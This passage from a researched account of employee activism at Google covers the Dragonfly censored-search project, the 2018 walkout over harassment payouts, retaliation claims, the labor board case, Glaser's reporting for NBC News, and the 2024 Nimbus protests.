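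Gizmodo called signing by name an "extraordinary risk." The August letter had circulated inside Google, and BuzzFeed News printed it without the signatures. In November, employees signed with their full names and job titles on a public website, where any manager, future employer or stranger could find them. They knew what strangers might do, because Liz Fong-Jones and others had received threats in 2017 after message-board comments leaked. Fong-Jones signed anyway. It was also less clear that labor law would protect the signers, because this letter was mostly about a product's effects on people in another country, not working conditions. The 700 public signatures may therefore well show as much commitment as the 1,400 internal ones.

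### The case for Dragonfly

Google usually defended the project by saying it was too preliminary to judge. In October, Pichai said, "We don't know whether we would or could do this in China," but added that it was important to explore, according to The World's *This Google engineer was asked to create a censored version* (2018). One person with knowledge of Dragonfly rejected this, telling The Intercept that the team had intended to launch "from day one." Ross LaJeunesse, Google's former head of international relations, later said much the same in The Verge's *Former Google human rights chief says he was ‘sidelined’*.

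Some employees wanted Dragonfly to go ahead, and Newton (2018), in *Dueling employee petitions have revealed a deep divide within Google over China*, reported petitions on both sides. Some supporters put growth first, and China had more than 750 million internet users. Others, as Meyer (2018) noted in *Google Employees Outraged Over Its Chinese Search Engine*, thought Google's mission to make the world's information universally accessible required being in China. Meyer also quoted Brin's 2010 reply to this argument, in which Brin granted that people could always say "a little bit is better than nothing," but thought that a company eventually had to refuse on moral grounds. An employee born in Beijing, who had worked for Google in China in 2006, told colleagues it was naive to think Google could fight censorship by going back.

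The argument from Google's mission has some force against the complaint about censorship, because people in China already lived with censored search and a second search engine might have given them better answers to ordinary questions. It does much less to justify the logging. Baidu's users may already have run similar risks, but with Dragonfly, Google itself would have created the records that could put someone in prison. Zunger seems to have held roughly this view. He could not approve the project "in good conscience" as it stood, but he hoped Google would fix it and produce something valuable for ordinary Chinese people.

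### Pichai before Congress

Pichai testified to the House Judiciary Committee on 11 December. According to The Intercept (2018), he said that Google had "no plans to launch a search service in China" and that at one point "we had over 100 people on it," though the publication's sources put the figure closer to 300. David Cicilline, a Democrat from Rhode Island, asked him to rule out launching a tool for censorship and surveillance. Pichai would not, and said it was ideal "to explore possibilities." The Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that he said Google would brief Congress before going ahead. He repeatedly qualified his answers with "right now." In *"No" to a Google Search Engine with Chinese Characteristics*, the advocacy group Human Rights in China (2018) replied that Google should rule out the project permanently.

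Glaser and Oremus opened the next day's If Then with the hearing. The notes for Slate's *Warehouse Workers Bring Amazon To The Table* (2018) list as topics what they had learned and "what we wish Congress might've asked," which suggests that the questioning had disappointed them. Columbia Journalism Review (2018) also criticized the hearing, calling the vast majority of the questions shallow grandstanding, technologically uninformed, or both. The questions on China were among the better ones, because they got Pichai to admit publicly how many people had worked on Dragonfly and that he would not rule it out.

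### How Dragonfly ended

Google had already begun winding the project down. The privacy team had learned from Gallagher's August reporting that engineers were using search data from 265.com, which privacy staff should have reviewed first. The team confronted the executives in charge, and Google told the engineers to stop using the data. The engineers instead used Chinese-language searches from countries such as the United States and Malaysia, which were a poor guide to what people in China search for. "The 265 data was integral to Dragonfly," one source said. By 17 December Google had moved several groups of engineers to other work.

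That month Caesar Sengupta, one of the executives leading Dragonfly, told the team in a confidential message that "currently we have no plans to launch." Employees who distrusted this wording began watching the project's code. The Intercept (2019) reported in March that they had counted about 500 changes in December and more than 400 over January and February, and that about 100 people were still assigned to the project's budget. The usual rate had been 150 to 500 changes a month, so activity in the new year was toward the low end, and sources said it could just be people finishing their work. Colin McMillen, an engineer who had quit in February, expected Google to try again "in a year or two" under another name.

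By May, Google had said it had stopped work on Dragonfly, according to The Intercept (2019). In July, Fortune (2019) reported that Google had terminated the project and that employees had helped stop it.

It is hard to say how large a role the protests played, because Dragonfly was in some trouble before they began. It needed Beijing's approval, and the trade war between the United States and China had slowed the talks. Sengupta wrote that managers had told the team in July, before the leak, that they could not make much progress for the time being. But that same month Gomes gave instructions to have the app ready for when the politics changed. Without the leak, Google would probably have finished the app and waited.

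The leak therefore looks like the decisive event. Both the press and the staff were responsible for it, since at least one of Gallagher's sources said they were acting out of ethical concern. The leak also gave the privacy team the information it needed to cut off the data. The letters, the senators who condemned the project and the human rights groups made it harder for Google to repair the damage, and two sources credited the leaks and the backlash with forcing executives to shelve Dragonfly. The hearing came too late to have caused the wind-down, though the prospect of it may have contributed. Human rights groups had the least direct access. Poulson complained that a joint letter from 14 of them could not "even make it into the discussions" inside Google, but employees who joined Amnesty's campaign in November brought the groups' arguments into the company.

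## The walkout and the claims of retaliation

The walkout of 1 November 2018 came between the two Dragonfly letters but had a different cause. On 25 October The New York Times reported that Google had paid Andy Rubin, the creator of its Android software, $90 million to leave in 2014 after an employee accused him of coercing her into oral sex. A week later about 20,000 people walked out. Within four months they had won a change in Google's employment contracts. Two of the organizers had left by the end of July 2019 after accusing the company of retaliation.

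### From the Times report to the walkout

Google did not deny the substance of the report, though Rubin did. *Google Workers Are Planning a Walkout this Week. Here's What They're Protesting* (Dobush, 2018) reports that Pichai and the head of human resources emailed staff that the company had fired 48 people for sexual harassment in the previous two years. Thirteen of them were senior managers, and none had received an exit package. These figures did not cover Rubin, who had left well before that period, so they did little to reassure anyone angry about him.

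Over the weekend, employees in an internal group for women engineers upvoted a post that proposed a walkout, and by Monday more than 200 people planned to join. The organizers included Claire Stapleton, a marketing manager at YouTube whose email to colleagues helped start the protest, and Meredith Whittaker, who ran a research group at Google and had organized against Maven. Pichai told staff in advance that the company would support those who took part, so walking out was probably less risky than signing the public letter against Dragonfly later that month.

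The protest began in Tokyo, where about 100 employees walked out, and spread across time zones as the working day progressed. Segarra (2018), in *More Than 20,000 Google Employees Participated in Walkout Over Sexual Harassment Policy*, includes both employees and contractors in the figure of more than 20,000. *Labor battles at Google* (2020), a set of slides hosted by Princeton's computer science department, gives a total of over 30,000. The lower figure is about five times the number who signed the Maven letter.

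Slate had a source inside X, Alphabet's experimental lab, where Richard DeVaul, another executive accused in the Times report, still worked. The source thought Google's founders had "sheltered" such men because they valued the men's work. Dobush credits this to Slate without naming a reporter, so it is unclear whether Glaser reported it. On 14 November, Oremus hosted If Then's segment about the walkout. Two weeks later, he and Glaser discussed what employee organizing at technology companies had accomplished and where it might lead, according to the episode notes on Ivy.fm.

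### What the organizers asked for and what they got

The organizers made five demands, the last of which had two parts. Google first responded on 8 November.

| Demand | Google's response |
|---|---|
| End forced arbitration for harassment and discrimination | Optional for individual harassment and assault claims from November 2018; ended for all employee disputes in 2019 |
| Commit to ending inequity in pay and opportunity | No new commitment |
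| Publish a report on sexual harassment | More detail, but in a report for employees |
| Create a clear, safe and anonymous way to report misconduct worldwide | Promised to combine its reporting channels and improve support |
| Have the chief diversity officer report directly to the chief executive | Not granted |
| Put an employee representative on the board | Not granted |

Ending forced arbitration was the clearest win, because coworkers with similar complaints are more likely to hear of a case that goes to court. Google's first offer to end it left out discrimination and group claims, and the organizers kept up the pressure. On 21 November, six of them, including Whittaker and Stapleton, explained in a podcast interview, The Verge's *After 20,000 workers walked out, Google said it got the message* (2018), why the response was inadequate. In February 2019 Google ended forced arbitration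 for its employees altogether, but it didn't reopen claims it had already settled. The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that by November some organizers had moved on to fighting mandatory arbitration at the federal level. A 2022 federal law lets people take sexual harassment and assault claims to court despite arbitration clauses.

The demand on pay was harder to settle because the two sides measured different things. In March 2019 Google announced that, according to its annual pay review, men in one large group of engineers were due to be paid less than women in the same job. On If Then that week, Glaser recommended a Wired article titled "Are Men at Google Paid Less than Women? Not Really." The review compared people at the same job level, so it could not detect whether Google hired women at lower levels than equally qualified men, which was one of the complaints.

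Google's contract workers gained less than its employees. They made up more than half of the workforce, according to Logic, and their insecure position put them at greater risk of retaliation if they reported harassment. The organizers had included them in the demands, but most contract workers sign their employment agreements with staffing firms, and Google did not require those firms to drop arbitration. In April 2019, after a protest over contractors it had let go from its voice assistant team, Google said it would require its US suppliers to pay at least $15 an hour and offer health insurance and parental leave.

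That year, Google contractors employed by HCL America formed a union. *The Future of Tech Labor* (Sum, Konvicka and colleagues, 2025) calls it the first tech union in the United States to be recognized through the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces workers' right to act together. Axios' *Tech's new labor unrest* (2019) described the division between employees and contractors at the largest companies as a "two-caste system."

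### What linked the walkout to the AI disputes

The New York Times, as excerpted by the Benton Institute, listed the Pentagon work and the censored search engine for China among the issues behind the walkout, but put the handling of sexual harassment "above all." These issues are separate, and a Google engineer could easily have cared about one and not the others.

The disputes shared organizers and a complaint that employees had too little power. The August letter on Dragonfly had asked for rank-and-file employees to take part in ethics reviews, and the walkout's organizers asked for an employee on the board. Both groups also wanted Google to disclose things it had kept private. Google granted neither request for a formal role in decisions. Its largest concession, on arbitration, did not reduce management's control of the company.

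The walkout differed from the earlier protests more in its method than in its complaint. Whittaker described the earlier protests to the Rosa Luxemburg Stiftung as "entreating power," meaning well-organized dissent that used the proper channels to ask for better decisions. The walkout was a brief work stoppage. The organizers also had help from outside Google. The Tech Workers Coalition (2018) reprinted their statement in its newsletter and gave a phone number for anyone facing retaliation, but warned that it could not provide legal aid.

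### The ethics council and the claims of retaliation

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an outside council of eight people to advise it on AI ethics. One was Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, whose statements about transgender people and immigrants led more than 2,000 employees to sign a petition for her removal. Another member ran a drone company. A third, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, declined to serve. Google dissolved the council on 4 April.

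The employees had asked Google to remove one member, but Google dissolved the whole council. They probably did not lose much, since the council could only advise, but its end left Google's own reviewers solely responsible for the AI Principles. Whittaker, who also co-led the AI Now Institute at New York University, had supported the petition.

On 22 April Whittaker and Stapleton accused Google of retaliation in an internal letter. Wired reported on the letter, as did *Employees Accuse Google of Retaliating Against Them for Their Organizing Efforts* (Kowitt, 2019). Whittaker wrote that, after Google disbanded the council, managers told her she would have to abandon her work on AI ethics and at AI Now to stay at the company. Stapleton wrote that two months after the walkout her manager told her she would be demoted and lose half of her team. When she complained to human resources, her manager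 began ignoring her and she was told to take medical leave, though she was not sick. After she hired a lawyer, Google investigated and reversed the demotion, at least on paper.

Google said that it had investigated and found no retaliation, and that it often reorganizes teams. Any large company does, which makes claims like these hard to judge from outside. The timing supports both women's claims, and so does the reversal of Stapleton's demotion, although Google might have reversed it only to avoid a lawsuit. Employees held a sit-in on 1 May, where people shared their own accounts of retaliation. Stapleton left in June and Whittaker in July.

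A week after the sit-in, Glaser discussed the longer history behind these events on If Then with Mar Hicks, a historian whose book *Programmed Inequality* describes how Britain pushed women out of computing. According to the notes on Ivy.fm, they talked about how the industry's old aversion to organized labor was "clashing with recent worker actions" at companies like Google and Uber. Uber drivers in several cities went on strike the day the episode came out. A historian could show listeners that Google's current executives were not solely to blame for the conflict there.

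Sum and colleagues add that the industry's workers were less averse to organizing than this history might suggest. In the 1960s and 1970s, a group called Computer People for Peace protested the Vietnam War at computing conferences, and Black employees at IBM formed their own alliance. But no American tech union succeeded in that period, and organizing returned to Silicon Valley in the 1990s among subcontracted shuttle drivers, guards and cafeteria staff.

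### Glaser on the new speech rules

Google's rules of 23 August 2019 went further than its 2018 rules by discouraging political debate at work. The 2018 rules limited offensive language, personal attacks and trolling, and allowed human resources to review posts that employees or volunteer moderators flagged, 9to5Google reported. In a 2019 passage quoted by Morris, Google wrote that sharing ideas builds community, but "disrupting the workday to have a raging debate over politics" does not. A spokeswoman said that the new rules followed "a year of increased incivility on our internal platforms" and that employees had asked for clearer ones, according to HR Dive.

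Google also had a business reason to quiet its employee forums, which would have applied even if everyone on them had been polite. Glaser's article of 26 August quotes a company memo which says that billions of people rely on Google for reliable information and that it must "honor that trust." Conservatives were accusing the company of political bias, and six days earlier Glaser had written about a "bogus study" which alleged that Google manipulated votes. Leaked arguments between employees were useful to such critics.

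In the article, Glaser is skeptical of the old culture and describes the new rules as ending a freedom that had always been conditional. In a more ambitious comparison with content moderation, quoted by Arnold, Glaser writes that harassment inside Google "never prodded the company to do anything" about harm to users until that harm threatened democracy and lawmakers began to talk about regulation.

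A Bloomberg report that Glaser and Oremus had discussed on the 3 April episode of If Then provides some evidence for this. According to the report, YouTube executives ignored employees who raised concerns about the spread of harmful videos.

The comparison is a weaker guide to what Google should have done, because in an office the people enforcing the rules are also the people employees are complaining about. Even if both problems came from too little oversight, stricter forum rules would not necessarily have been an improvement. A ban on "raging" political debate could protect someone from abuse, but it could also stop a petition against a government contract. US labor law set some limit on such rules. In a settlement with the NLRB that September over older complaints, Google agreed to post a notice telling employees they were free to discuss working conditions.

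### The four firings and the labor board

In November 2019 Google fired four employees who had been active in protests: Laurence Berland, Rebecca Rivers, Paul Duke and Sophie Waldman. Rivers had helped circulate a petition that August against working with US immigration agencies, and Berland had protested YouTube's handling of hate speech. Google said it fired the four for violating its policies on accessing sensitive data, Fortune (2019) reported. The employees replied that they had looked at documents and calendars open to any colleague. Google had also hired IRI Consultants, which advises employers on resisting unions. One employee critical of the activists wrote on an internal board that colleagues wanted to do their jobs without having to "deal with a new cycle of outrage every few days."

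In December Google fired a fifth employee, the security engineer Kathryn Spiers, who had written a browser notice telling coworkers of their right to organize. A year later the NLRB issued a complaint alleging that Google had spied on employees and illegally fired Berland and Spiers. The agency took up the claims of the other three fired employees in 2021.

An NLRB complaint means that the agency's lawyers found the charges strong enough to prosecute, and a judge then has to decide whether the company broke the law. Collective Action in Tech, a site run by supporters of the movement, overstated this a little when it wrote soon after the complaint that "even the NLRB now says" Google broke the law. No judge decided the case, because Google settled privately, first with Berland in 2021 and later with the others. Evidence from the case showed that between late 2018 and early 2020 Google ran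 an anti-union effort called Project Vivian, which one of its employment lawyers described as a way to convince employees that "unions suck."

In January 2021, about a month after the complaint, Google workers announced the Alphabet Workers Union. It is a minority union, which people join voluntarily and which can't negotiate a contract on everyone's behalf. But it can admit both employees and contract workers without first winning an NLRB election.

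### Glaser's reports for NBC News

Glaser published little original reporting on Google's workplace while at Slate, but published more after moving to NBC News. *Current and ex-employees allege Google drastically rolled back diversity and inclusion programs* (Glaser, 2020) drew on accounts from eight current and former employees. They said that since 2018 Google had cut back its diversity training and left jobs on the diversity team unfilled or outsourced them. Seven said Google had ended Sojourn, a program on racial justice and implicit bias that held its last sessions in 2018.

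The sources believed that Google wanted to avoid seeming anti-conservative. The Next Web's *Employees say Google cut diversity programs to make conservatives happy* (2020) reports that Google denied this and said Sojourn was hard to use worldwide because it dealt mostly with American issues. The end of Sojourn is well supported, and Google conceded it. The motive is less certain, since none of the quoted sources describes being present when executives decided, but the alleged motive fits the pressure Glaser had written about the previous August.

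Ten Democratic members of the House wrote to Pichai to ask what the company had cut. In June, NBC News reported that after the murder of George Floyd, Pichai had directed staff to a page offering three courses on being a better ally, but that employees could not sign up for two of them. Google said people could join a waiting list. Hundreds of employees criticized the company on the message board of its Black employees' group, where the second most popular demand was to bring back Sojourn. Black people made up 3.7% of Google's employees and 2.6% of its leadership. Nine current and former employees said Black workers were concentrated among the contract workers, for whom Google publishes no such data.

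In March 2021 NBC reported that Google had repeatedly advised employees who complained of racism or sexism to take mental health leave, according to Business Insider's *Former employees claim Google told them to take mental health leave* (2021). One Black woman who reported her manager said human resources suggested she either coach the manager or take medical leave. Gizmodo quoted her as saying she had seen other leaders go on such leave "and then disappear." Some employees returned to new managers who did not know their work well enough to support a promotion. Google said it investigated every complaint rigorously.

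Glaser discussed the report on KQED's *Google Advised Mental Health Leave to Employees Who Called Out Racism*, a radio program that also covered the firing of Timnit Gebru, who had co-led Google's AI ethics team. The report makes Stapleton's 2019 account more credible, because people who had no part in the walkout described the same advice. It doesn't prove retaliation in any single case, since a human resources officer might have good intentions in suggesting leave to someone in distress.

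### Protest and punishment since 2024

In April 2024, employees held sit-ins at Google's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, over Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government that Google shares with Amazon. Police arrested nine of them. Google fired 28 people the next day and about 50 in all, according to the protesters' group, No Tech for Apartheid. Some of those fired said they had only been nearby. Google said that it had confirmed each person's involvement and that protesters had kept colleagues from working.

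Google responded much more harshly to the 2024 protest than to the 2018 walkout, when it fired nobody simply for taking part, but the 2024 protest was also more disruptive and less clearly protected by labor law. Employees occupied an executive's office over one of Google's customers, whereas in 2018 they left their own desks over their working conditions, with the chief executive's blessing. Even so, a change in Google probably explains some of the difference, because its employees' bargaining position had become much weaker.

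Google workers kept petitioning the company after the firings. In early 2026, hundreds signed a petition asking Google to disclose and end its business with US immigration agencies, in addition to the letter on classified military work. Rivers had circulated a similar demand seven years earlier.

Stapleton published a memoir in 2026. In Next Big Idea Club's *The Hidden Cost of Loving Where You Work*, a walkout organizer credits the protest with ending forced arbitration for "hundreds of thousands of employees." The organizer has no regrets, but adds that those who improve an institution "are not always the people those institutions know how to keep." The number is too high for Google's staff in 2019, but plausible if it includes everyone hired since or employees of the other companies that changed their policies.

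The best evidence on whether Google's experience is typical comes from Sum and colleagues, who interviewed 44 labor organizers from 28 US workplaces for about 90 minutes each. The researchers recruited them through social media, a conference, personal referrals and the Tech Workers Coalition's online chat. Contract workers at one large company described the same two tiers the walkout's organizers objected to, and one earned "literally a third" of what the person across the desk did. Several interviewees saw layoffs or firings as retaliation, and one company shut down its internal chat for weeks after learning of a union drive. One organizer had seen the NLRB penalize an employer but thought the penalty was trivial next to the company's revenue.

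The sample can't show how common any of this is, because it consists of people who chose to organize. Most were full-time employees, and only three worked for subcontractors of large technology companies. Three of the four researchers disclose that they had been heavily involved in union campaigns. The interviews are more useful for explaining why organizing is difficult. For instance, US law keeps workers in other countries out of an American bargaining unit, and one organizer thought this had helped management defeat a union by setting the two groups against each other. The 2018 walkout, which began in Tokyo, didn't face this restriction, but it left no organization that could bargain with Google.
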